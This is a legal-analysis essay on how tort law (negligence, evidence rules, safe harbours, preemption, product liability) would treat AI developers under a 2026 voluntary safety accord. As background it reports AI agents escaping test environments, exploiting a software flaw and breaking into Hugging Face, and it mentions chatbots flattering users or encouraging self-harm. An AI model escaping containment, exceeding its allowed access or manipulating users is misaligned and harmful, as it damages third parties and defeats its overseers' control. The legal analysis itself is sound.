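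If a developer kept no useful logs, a plaintiff could cite *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) to argue that the developer should have to disprove causation. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in the absence of one, and nobody saw how it happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. The plaintiff could argue that missing monitoring also deprives them of evidence. But the motel had broken a safety statute, so a developer that had only fallen short of the accord could say that the case does not apply.

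### The internal team that tests the controls

To show that a developer had no real testing team, a plaintiff would look at job descriptions, budgets, test reports and lists of unresolved faults. A team might exist in name while its members spent their time building models. It might also find faults that nobody fixed, or leave a dangerous activity outside its scope.

Anthropic's account gives examples of two of these weaknesses. In April 2026 the company began a large effort to strengthen its security and moved about 150 product engineers to that and related work. It later concluded that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Human reviewers also sometimes dismissed valid automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. The first weakness would be more useful to a plaintiff, because the July incidents happened in evaluations that the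 security work had missed. Anthropic suspects that flaws in training also contributed to its models' behaviour, but presents this as a hypothesis.

To prove causation, the plaintiff must also show that a competent team would have tested the control that failed, found the fault, and got someone to fix it before the accident. This is easiest with a simple fault that lasted for months. Anthropic's test environments had internet access that was supposed to be closed, and a tester could have discovered that in minutes by trying to open a web page. Proof is much harder with a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, such as the one OpenAI's agents found. Few internal teams would have found that flaw before the agents did, although a good team might have recommended a second barrier in case the first failed.

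### The external auditor

A plaintiff can easily prove that a company had no external auditor, since the company either has a contract with one or doesn't. To show that an audit was superficial, the plaintiff would use the contract to establish what the auditor agreed to examine, and the auditor's working papers to establish what the company let it see. An auditor who interviewed managers but never saw the test environment could not have said much about whether that environment was sealed.

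An auditor visits only occasionally, and the company doesn't have to follow its advice. The plaintiff therefore has to show that the fault already existed when the auditor would have come, that the audit would have covered it, that a competent auditor would have noticed it, and that the company would have acted in time. If, for illustration, each step independently had an 80% chance, the chance of all four would be about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), too low for the plaintiff to win even though each step is likely.

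Anthropic's fourth incident would help a defendant here. The company had searched its records specifically for break-ins and had every reason to be thorough, yet it still missed one. The defendant could argue that an outside auditor on a routine visit would have done no better. The plaintiff might answer that the auditor needed only to ask whether anyone had checked the network settings, not to find a break-in.

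A missing audit would be easiest to link to an injury if the fault was basic and long-standing and the company usually fixed what its auditors found. If the company had promptly corrected every fault found in its last three audits, a jury could reasonably infer that it would have corrected this one.

### The board committee

The evidence of a missing or hollow committee would be its charter, its members' ties to the company, and its agendas and minutes. A committee would look hollow if it met twice a year and spent ten minutes on safety, or if it never received the auditors' reports.

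Linking such a committee to a particular injury is difficult because directors do not watch agents or configure networks. To prevent the injury, staff would have had to send the committee the right report, and the directors would have had to understand it and order a change that engineers then carried out. OpenAI wrote that in early July even the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see the significance of what the agents were doing, so staff would probably not have sent the right report. The June alert came only two weeks before the breach, so a committee that met quarterly would probably have met too late.

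OpenAI also had an independent safety committee at the time, and it did not prevent the breach. Such committees may still be useful, but this example makes it harder to argue that another company's accident happened because it lacked one.

The committee is more relevant to slow decisions that directors plausibly control. Suppose managers asked for money to rebuild an insecure test environment, the company refused for a year, and an agent then escaped from that environment. A plaintiff could argue that independent directors would have approved the spending. Evidence of how the board usually treated such requests would help.

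Board records can also increase the damages. In California, a plaintiff who wants punitive damages from a corporation must generally prove by clear and convincing evidence that an officer, director or managing agent was personally responsible for, or approved, malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. Minutes showing that directors discussed a dangerous fault and chose to leave it could be strong evidence of that disregard, so an active committee may create evidence that would not otherwise exist.

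### Audit reports as evidence

An audit report can help a plaintiff more than the absence of an audit. Suppose an auditor reports in March that nobody verifies whether test environments are closed to the internet, and recommends a check that would take two days. Managers mark the item as low priority, and in June an agent gets out through an open connection and disables equipment at a hospital. The report shows that the company knew of the fault and that a quick remedy was available. It also settles much of the dispute about causation, because the plaintiff no longer has to guess what an auditor would have found.

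If the agent had got out in some other way, the report would be much weaker evidence. The company could also defend its decision if it had investigated the finding and had good reasons to think the auditor was wrong, or if it had been fixing more dangerous faults first. An explanation written in March would be more convincing than one given by a witness after the accident.

The hearsay rule would rarely keep such a report out of evidence, because the plaintiff could offer it only to show that the company had received a warning. Whether the company has to hand the report over before trial matters more.

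In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman asked for the minutes of his ship's safety committee. The company argued that forcing it to disclose honest self-criticism would discourage safety reviews. A federal appeals court ordered the company to disclose the minutes, reasoning that companies have good reasons to carry out routine reviews anyway, including the wish to avoid accidents and lawsuits. The accord calls for internal teams and auditors to report to a board committee, and their reports would be very similar to those minutes.

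Companies sometimes have their lawyers hire the investigators so that they can claim the legal protection for documents prepared for litigation. OpenAI's outside lawyers retained experts after the Hugging Face breach, including the security firm CrowdStrike. This approach does not always work. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report by the security firm Mandiant on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a very similar report without any lawsuit. A developer that commissions regular audits because it signed the accord would have even more trouble claiming that it did so for litigation.

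Some companies may respond by asking auditors to report orally or soften their conclusions. That could backfire, since a jury may wonder why a company that paid for an audit did not want to read the results.

### What the developer knew at the time

A jury must judge conduct as of the time it happened, so the plaintiff has to show that the developer could have foreseen then that an agent might get into someone else's computers. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that the exact sequence of events was foreseeable. Foreseeability became much easier to prove against most of the industry in the summer of 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* argued that two disclosures in nine days did not establish a pattern but did establish that the risk was "no longer hypothetical".

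OpenAI had its own earlier warnings. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent get internet access it was not supposed to have. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, so OpenAI could not rely on its leaders' ignorance. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, a central allegation in a nonprofit's lawsuit over the breach is that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok. The allegation is unproven, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

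A plaintiff suing over Anthropic's April incident would have a weaker case on knowledge. Anthropic did not learn of the incident until July, and OpenAI had not yet disclosed its own breach. The plaintiff would have to argue that Anthropic should have reviewed its transcripts sooner.

Jurors may not keep these dates apart. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warned that they may treat unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. Once people know an accident happened, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A judge can tell jurors to ignore hindsight, but that instruction is hard to follow.

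Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, and California's Evidence Code has a similar rule. Hugging Face therefore could not prove that OpenAI was careless in July by showing that OpenAI installed better monitoring afterwards. The same objection might apply to OpenAI's signing of the accord in September, although a promise to improve controls is not clearly a "measure" under the rule until OpenAI carries it out.

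The rule has several limits that would matter in an AI case:

- A plaintiff may use later measures for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. If an OpenAI witness testified that nobody could have monitored these tests in real time, the plaintiff could show that the company was soon doing so. A well-prepared witness would say that it was possible but had not seemed necessary.
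- Many courts apply the rule to the repair itself and not to an investigation of what went wrong. OpenAI's statement that its present system would have given a day's warning is partly analysis and partly a description of the repair, so a judge might admit some of it and exclude the rest.
- Federal courts have generally not applied the rule to measures taken by someone other than the defendant. A plaintiff suing Meta could offer Anthropic's new controls, although improvements made in August say little about what was reasonable in July.
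- The rule covers only measures taken after the injury in the lawsuit. If an agent caused harm in 2027, the plaintiff could use everything that the developer did in 2026.

The 2026 disclosures will probably matter more in lawsuits over future accidents than in lawsuits over the incidents disclosed. A developer that described real-time monitoring as necessary in August 2026 and dropped it a year later would have very little to say in its defence.

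### Strangers who lost only money or data

Even with strong evidence of breach and causation, many victims of incidents like those of 2026 would have trouble showing that the developer owed them a duty. The developer's ordinary duty of care covers a stranger whom its agent physically injures, but if the agent only costs the stranger money, courts in most states start from the position that the developer owed no duty. This is called the economic-loss rule.

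California's leading decision is *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A huge leak from a gas storage site near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes for months, and local businesses sued for lost income. The California Supreme Court accepted that the losses were foreseeable but held that the gas company had no duty to protect the businesses from them. The businesses had suffered no injury or property damage, and the court saw no sensible way to limit liability if everyone who lost trade could sue. A shop that lost a day's sales because an AI agent disrupted its payment provider would probably lose its case for the same reason.

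The court allowed for an exception when the parties have a special relationship. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a builder hired by a landlord took too long to renovate a restaurant's premises. The restaurant could sue him for lost profits because the work was meant to benefit it. An AI agent's victim usually has no such relationship with the developer.

Hugging Face would be in a better position than the shop, because the agents broke into its own systems and it could argue that they had damaged its property. Judges disagree about whether damage to data is physical damage, a question that has come up mainly in insurance disputes. A federal court in Arizona held in 2000 that an electronics distributor had suffered physical damage when a power cut wiped settings from its computers. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that damage to customers' data and software was not damage to tangible property.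 Copying files, as the agents did with Hugging Face's code, is even harder to describe as physical damage.

People whose personal information an agent took would have to rely on another group of cases. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves stole the records of about 62,000 current and former medical centre employees and used some of the records to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's highest court allowed the employees to sue for negligence because the employer had created the risk by collecting the data and storing it carelessly. A developer whose agent takes the data has arguably done more to create the risk than an employer who stores it badly. But courts in other states have rejected similar claims, and people who cannot show anyone misused their information may be unable to sue in federal court.

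The accord does little to remove this obstacle, because it addresses how carefully a developer should behave, not whom it must compensate. That may be one reason the first lawsuits over the incidents rely on statutes. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quoted the nonprofit's position that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". The nonprofit's claim under California's computer crime law does not depend on a duty of care. That law also lets the owner of a breached system recover the cost of checking it for damage, which negligence law might not allow. But the plaintiff must prove that the defendant acted knowingly and without permission, and a company whose agents escaped from a test will deny knowingly doing anything to the victim.

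## Whether following the accord protects a developer

A developer with all four layers in place can offer its compliance with the accord as evidence that it took reasonable care, but compliance is not a complete defence. Some legislatures protect companies that follow a safety standard, though these standards are usually far more precise than the accord. California and New York included no such defence in their laws on frontier models, and the main federal bill would probably not affect ordinary negligence claims.

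### Compliance as evidence

A company that obeys a safety statute can still be negligent. Under section 16 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, compliance is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may find that the company should have taken further precautions. Legislatures tend to write minimum rules for ordinary situations and may not revise them for years. In *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), a train had killed a man at a Detroit street crossing. The US Supreme Court let the jury consider whether the railway should have posted a flagman there, although no statute or regulator had required one.

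Courts occasionally treat a legal minimum as enough. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a baby developed Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that damages the brain and liver, after taking aspirin. The label warned of the risk in English, which his mother could not read. The California Supreme Court would not let a jury require a warning in Spanish, because legislators and regulators had considered the issue and required only English. A developer could not easily apply that reasoning to the accord, because no legislature or agency compared the four layers with other possible precautions and decided that they were sufficient.

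A jury may also be wary of the accord because it comes from the companies it would protect. Judge Hand refused to let the towing trade set its own standard in *The T.J. Hooper*, and Wheeler (2026) makes a similar point in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, arguing that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Trump, the accord's chief supporter, praised the industry's capacity for "tremendous self-policing", according to a summary of Newsweek's coverage in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A plaintiff's lawyer could read that phrase to the jury and point out that no hospital, customer or injured person signed the accord.

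The companies' authorship makes the accord more persuasive when a plaintiff cites it against a signatory, since companies rarely exaggerate what they ought to do. A developer citing it in its own favour needs better support, and records of how the layers worked would probably help most. For example, an auditor's report of a serious fault, with proof that engineers fixed it within a week, is much stronger evidence of care than the document that called for the audit.

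The layers may be more useful against a claim for punitive damages. A company that paid for real audits and acted on them could argue convincingly that it had not consciously disregarded people's safety, even if the jury found it had been careless on one occasion.

### Ohio's safe harbour for cybersecurity

A safe harbour gives a defendant more certainty because a legislature has decided in advance what counts as enough care. The Ohio Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives companies an affirmative defence when someone sues them in tort claiming that poor security caused a data breach. An affirmative defence defeats the claim if the defendant proves it.

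To use the defence, the company must have created, maintained and followed a written cybersecurity programme with administrative, technical and physical safeguards. The programme must suit the company's size, its activities, the sensitivity of its data, and the resources and tools available to it. It must also "reasonably conform" to a framework that the Act names, such as the Cybersecurity Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the ISO 27000 family of international standards, or the CIS Critical Security Controls. When the publisher of a framework revises it, companies have a year to conform to the new version.

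A court can compare the company's conduct with these frameworks. The current CIS controls, for instance, list 153 safeguards, such as keeping an inventory of devices. Lawyers can still argue about whether a programme conformed "reasonably", but an expert can use the list to identify what was missing.

If a state passed a similar law that named the accord instead, a developer would have to prove that its controls were "robust" and its auditor "independent", but the accord defines neither word. The court would probably ask what a reasonable developer would have done, a question that a safe harbour should make unnecessary. A developer could also qualify by setting itself easy targets, because the auditor checks only whether controls work as intended.

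Ohio's existing defence would do little to protect a developer whose agent breaks into another organisation. It covers companies that hold personal information, so a hospital whose patient records were stolen might use it, but the developer of the agent that stole them probably could not. Some other states offer less protection. Connecticut's 2021 law, for example, protects companies with qualifying security programmes only from punitive damages. This limit may be a sensible compromise for a new technology, because injured people can still recover their losses.

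### Verification in return for protection

Several proposals would give AI developers a safe harbour based on outside verification. In most, the government would license private bodies to examine developers' safety work. A developer that volunteered and passed would get a defence to some tort claims or a legal presumption that it took reasonable care. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have set up such a scheme, but the legislature did not pass it that year.

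Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), argues that courts set the standard of care too late and without enough expertise. Judges and juries decide what was reasonable only after someone has been hurt, and Fathom expects the technology will have changed so much by then that companies will learn very little from the verdict about what to do next. It wants experts to update the standards constantly and companies to have clear, affordable ways of meeting them. Because Fathom also accepts that plaintiffs must be able to have their cases heard in court, it has to explain how far verification should protect a developer from liability, which its essay on the subject leaves open.

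The timing problem is real, but Fathom may overstate it. Companies also learn from settlements, insurers' demands and early rulings, all of which can come years before a verdict. If a court refused to dismiss a case over missing network checks, other developers would learn something useful from the ruling even if no trial followed.

Dean Ball, a policy writer and Fathom fellow, considered several alternatives in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. In one, developers would accept a central regulator in return for complete protection from liability or firm limits on it. In another, the companies or a standards body would establish best practices, and a developer that met them would in effect have a safe harbour. Ball saw an advantage in keeping the practices optional, because a startup with a better idea could ignore them and rely on its insurance.

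He also thought that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses. That supports setting standards for catastrophic risk, but it does not obviously support protecting developers from lawsuits. In a later paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposed a narrower exchange, in which certified developers would get protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models.

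Ball conceded that a central regulator brings political problems and that limits on liability have historically eroded. A commenter on his essay pointed out that much of the debate is about injured strangers, who have no contract with the developer. If an agent injures a hospital patient and the developer has a certificate, a complete defence means the patient loses the right to sue and bears the loss, even if a cheap extra precaution would have prevented the injury.

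Verifiers may also be too lenient if developers choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities paid the credit rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. A licensing authority can reduce this problem by banning conflicts of interest and withdrawing licences, but it would need enough expertise to recognise a poor examination.

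The most detailed current proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is unusual in protecting the verifier. Section 5 of the bill, which was introduced in July, would make licensed IVOs immune from claims over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity might encourage firms to enter a market whose risks might otherwise deter them. But it would also remove the threat of lawsuits for careless approvals, so keeping verifiers careful would depend mostly on the licensing rules.

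A presumption of reasonable care would protect a developer less than immunity or a complete defence. On its own, it might change little, because the plaintiff already has to prove breach. If the presumption disappears once the plaintiff offers some contrary evidence, the plaintiff's burden stays roughly the same. The presumption would matter more if the statute also required unusually strong evidence to overcome it.

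### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's statute on frontier models, exactly a year before the accord, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

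SB 53 does not let injured people sue for violations, and it gives developers no defence to negligence claims. A plaintiff could still use it as a benchmark by comparing a developer's conduct with the developer's published framework, which should be much more specific than the accord. The accord goes further in some respects, because SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an independent audit.

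A plaintiff might also argue that breaking SB 53 creates a presumption of carelessness under California's version of negligence per se. That argument would be difficult to make in a case like the Hugging Face breach, because the statute addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A court could reasonably conclude that the legislature did not write it to prevent the theft of a few code repositories.

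New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The version legislators first passed would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule would have closely resembled a statutory standard of care, but the amendments removed it. The final law relies on publication and incident reporting, leaves enforcement to the state, and gives developers no protection from tort claims.

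A later state law could have a larger effect if it required the external audit, which neither of these statutes does. Skipping the audit might then count as breach in that state, while elsewhere it would only depart from a voluntary accord.

### Federal testing before release

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up the voluntary scheme for early access to frontier models that McDermott's lawyers warned about. The requested period of access before release was 90 days in an earlier draft and about a month in the final order, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The accounting firm EY noted that several developers had already agreed in May to give NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access.

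The order is in force. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that by early August the administration had settled a framework for the testing, with a classified threshold for which models it covers. It is less clear what developers get in return. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts that the scheme would work while the trade-offs remained uncertain.

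Following the accord does not protect a developer from tort claims, because an executive order cannot grant immunity under state law without authority from Congress. A developer could try to tell a jury that government experts had tested its model and raised no objection. The value of that evidence would depend on what the experts examined, and a plaintiff would want to see their results. If the results were classified, they might be unavailable to both sides, and a judge could then be reluctant to let the developer mention the test.

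Taking part might also hurt a developer, because a warning from government testers, like a critical audit report, would be good evidence of what the company knew. Refusing to take part would be weaker evidence of carelessness, because the tests focus on national security and the scheme is new.

### Proposals to override state law

Federal law can override state law (preemption), but Congress has not yet overridden state AI laws in general. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set out a plan for challenging those laws. The order does not itself cancel any statute or block any negligence claim.

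In March 2026 the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence recommended that Congress set a single national standard and bar states from holding developers liable when other people use their models to break the law. The framework is only a recommendation, but if Congress adopted it, it could block a tort suit against a developer whose model a criminal used to plan an attack. It should not block a suit over a developer's own agent escaping from a test, because no third party used the model unlawfully. Tran (2026) warns in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that the line between a product's design and a user's conduct is hard to draw for generative AI.

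Congress has moved towards narrower preemption. A bipartisan House draft in June would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the Republican congressman Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter".

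The FRONTIER Act followed in July. Its sponsors described it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thought the bill was better than the earlier draft but still needed "critical changes" (ARI, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

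Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the section covers statutes already in force, but the sponsors' aim suggests that it would preempt much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The section exempts "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers. Negligence law is generally applicable, so the section would probably not preempt most negligence claims.

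A developer could still argue that a verdict based on a missing external audit imposes a requirement about auditing, which the bill reserves for federal law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the word "requirements" in a statute on medical devices covered duties under state tort law. The exception for general laws is a strong counterargument, but it may not be decisive.

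In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 car argued that it should have had an airbag. The governing statute said that complying with federal safety standards did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The Supreme Court nevertheless rejected her claim, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. If federal officials deliberately gave AI developers a choice of safety methods, a developer could likewise argue that it can't be held liable for not choosing a particular one.

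The accord cannot preempt anything, because it is not law. Even a federal decision to leave safety to the industry would not necessarily prevent a lawsuit. A developer might argue that the accord reflects such a decision, since the vice president emphasised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man sued over the death of his wife, who had fallen from a boat and been struck by its propeller. The Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided not to require them. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this decision did not prevent the lawsuit.

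The FRONTIER Act was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the midterm results could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

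### The accord as a minimum or a maximum

Plaintiffs will want courts to treat the accord as the minimum that reasonable care requires, and developers will want it treated as the maximum. Plaintiffs can argue that companies do not sign public commitments they expect to find difficult, so a developer that did only what the accord calls for may have done the least its industry would publicly accept. Developers can argue that if the leading companies and the president thought these four measures were appropriate, a jury should not add another requirement after an accident.

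People who favour self-regulation want courts to give voluntary standards enough weight to reward the companies that follow them, but not so much that companies are held liable merely for falling short. Ohio's legislature tried to achieve both by offering a defence to companies that followed a framework and stating that the Act did not create a minimum standard for the rest. Without a similar statute, courts will probably treat the accord as neither the minimum nor the maximum care required, so a developer could follow it and still lose, or depart from it and win by showing that its own methods were as good.

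Congress is considering making federal safety standards for cars a real maximum. Existing law still contains the sentence at issue in *Geier*, under which compliance "does not exempt" a manufacturer from common-law liability. A May 2026 draft from the House Transportation Committee (2026) would replace those words with "exempts" and limit the exemption to claims that a manufacturer should have exceeded the federal standard. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in August, has the same purpose. One of its sponsors, Obernolte, is also the lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, but that AI bill's section on state law has no equivalent sentence.

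The signatories themselves raised the possibility of codifying the four layers. The effect on lawsuits would depend on which kind of law a legislature passed:

- A law that required the layers and did not mention lawsuits would create a minimum. Skipping a layer might count as breach without further proof, while having all four would remain only evidence of care.
- A law that also barred claims against companies with all four layers would create a maximum. Injured people would then depend heavily on how well the legislature had defined the layers.
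- A law like Ohio's would require nothing but would give a defence to developers that chose to comply.

Any of these would need more precise wording than the accord's. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require large developers to have an independent audit every year, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. For the very largest developers, an IVO would also assess whether the safety framework was adequate, which the accord's third layer does not cover.

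Even precise wording can set a different test from negligence. Under the bill, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level if a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and an expected catastrophic loss of $5 billion would pass. But if a $10 million precaution would have cut the expected loss by $1 billion, leaving it out would be negligent under the *Carroll Towing* test. If a legislature made compliance with such a standard a complete defence, the developer would not be liable for that omission.

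## Product liability claims and strict liability

People who blame an AI system for an injury rarely plead negligence alone. Most of the private lawsuits pending against OpenAI also include product liability claims, which depend on whether the chatbot was defective. State attorneys general are suing mainly over what the company told the public. The accord will probably matter less in these cases than in a case about negligence alone, because its four layers describe how a company should manage its models. Most of the injuries in the pending suits are also not among the risks it names.

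### Design defects and warnings

Some product defects affect a single item, such as a cracked bottle. A chatbot's users all get much the same model, so plaintiffs in AI cases challenge its design or its warnings instead. Courts judge a design by one of two tests, and some states allow both.

- Risk against benefit. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and if leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff usually has to identify the alternative.
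- Consumer expectations. Under the *Restatement (Second)*, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The plaintiff does not need an alternative design.

The risk-benefit test is close to negligence. Dean Ball corrected one of his essays on this point, explaining in Hyperdimensional that the *Restatement (Third)* had moved design defects to a framework "more like negligence rather than strict liability". The test still differs from negligence because the jury compares one design with another instead of judging how careful the company was, so a product can be defective even if its engineers took care.

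Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), from the firm where Schildkraut works, describes safer designs that plaintiffs propose, such as a chatbot that refuses to discuss methods of self-harm or ends the conversation when a user is in crisis. The firm expects design claims to depend on whether such alternatives were feasible. A developer may also argue that an alternative has its own dangers, since a chatbot that ends the conversation could leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to.

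California law is favorable to plaintiffs in design defect cases. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's Supreme Court let plaintiffs use either the consumer expectations test or the risk-benefit test. It also held that once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court limited the consumer expectations test to cases where everyday experience tells people how safe a product should be.

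Plaintiffs will argue that anyone can see a chatbot should not encourage suicide. OpenAI could reply that it takes technical expertise to decide how a model should respond to a mentally ill person over weeks of conversation. If a judge agrees with the plaintiffs, the accord will be almost useless to either side. Few consumers have read it, so it is poor evidence of what they expect.

Plaintiffs also bring separate failure-to-warn claims, which, according to Arnold & Porter, allege that developers did not disclose risks such as confident falsehoods and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Even under strict liability, California requires the plaintiff to show that the manufacturer knew of the risk or could have known of it from the science of the time. The developer can also argue that the user would have ignored a warning. The accord does not mention warnings to users, so it adds nothing to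 this claim.

### Whether an AI app is a product

Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have often treated software as a service or as information. The leading AI decision so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. His mother sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology.

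In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including those for design defect and failure to warn. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties settled in January 2026.

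Arnold & Porter says the product question in *Garcia* remained open. That is somewhat cautious given what the judge wrote, but the ruling has limited force. The judge assumed that the mother's allegations were true, the ruling does not bind other courts, and the settlement removed any chance of an appeal.

The line between design and expression will be hard to apply to a language model. Many plaintiffs complain of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Training produces that tendency, so it looks like a design choice, but users encounter it only in what the model says.

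Product liability may also fail to cover harm from a model that the developer has not released. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking an internal test, and OpenAI had not supplied them to anyone. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* places internal deployment outside the doctrine's normal scope. The victim of a similar escape would probably have to rely on negligence or a statute. The accord's most specific commitment, on models that hack other systems, therefore addresses an injury that product liability may not cover.

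### Industry standards in Pennsylvania and California

Hurwitz and Lu found that standards rarely decide technology cases, but courts admit them as evidence in negligence cases. In design-defect cases, their admissibility varies by state.

Pennsylvania excludes evidence of compliance with safety standards from strict-liability cases. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), a carpenter was hurt when the platform of his mobile scaffold gave way. The manufacturer wanted to tell the jury that the scaffold complied with federal workplace rules and an industry standard. The trial judge excluded that evidence, the jury awarded $2.5 million, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the result. The lead opinion reasoned that compliance shows how the manufacturer behaved, while a strict-liability claim concerns the product, which can be dangerous even if the entire industry uses the same design.

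A developer facing a design claim in Pennsylvania therefore could not tell the jury that it had followed the accord. By the same reasoning, a plaintiff should not be able to use the accord to show that the developer fell short, although the cases have mostly concerned evidence offered by manufacturers. A plaintiff who also pleads negligence makes the accord relevant to that claim, but could drop the claim before trial if the developer turns out to have all four layers and good records of using them.

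California courts admit evidence of industry practice only for some purposes. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), William Kim lost control of a 2005 Toyota pickup on a mountain road and was badly injured. He argued that the truck should have had electronic stability control, which Toyota sold only as an option. Toyota presented evidence that no manufacturer then fitted it as standard on pickups, and the jury found for Toyota.

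The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict. It held that a manufacturer may not use industry practice to show that it acted reasonably or did what everyone else did, because a strict-liability claim does not depend on reasonable conduct. But evidence of industry practice may be admissible if it helps the jury weigh a design's risks and benefits. Rival manufacturers may have researched the balance between safety, cost and usefulness, and their choices can reflect what they learned. A judge can tell the jury to consider the evidence only when weighing the design's risks and benefits.

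Under *Kim*, a plaintiff could probably offer the accord to show that a developer can monitor a model while people are using it. A developer could argue that six informed companies had settled on the four layers, but this would be harder because the companies signed a common text at a White House meeting, whereas rivals' choices in *Kim* were informative because they came from independent research.

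The accord is also poorly suited to design claims in any state. A jury deciding whether a chatbot is defective compares it with a safer chatbot, and external audits and board committees are not part of a chatbot's design. Only the accord's first layer describes anything that could be, such as software that detects and interrupts dangerous conversations. A plaintiff could still argue that an audit would have revealed the defect, but that is a negligence argument about the company's conduct.

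### The private suits against OpenAI

The largest group of private cases is in California, so *Barker* and *Kim* will matter more to OpenAI than Pennsylvania's rule. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits and stayed them until a trial judge was assigned. Coordination puts cases from different counties before one judge for pretrial work without deciding their merits.

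The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Much of the litigation concerns GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The shared issue is whether GPT-4o is a defective product, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs.

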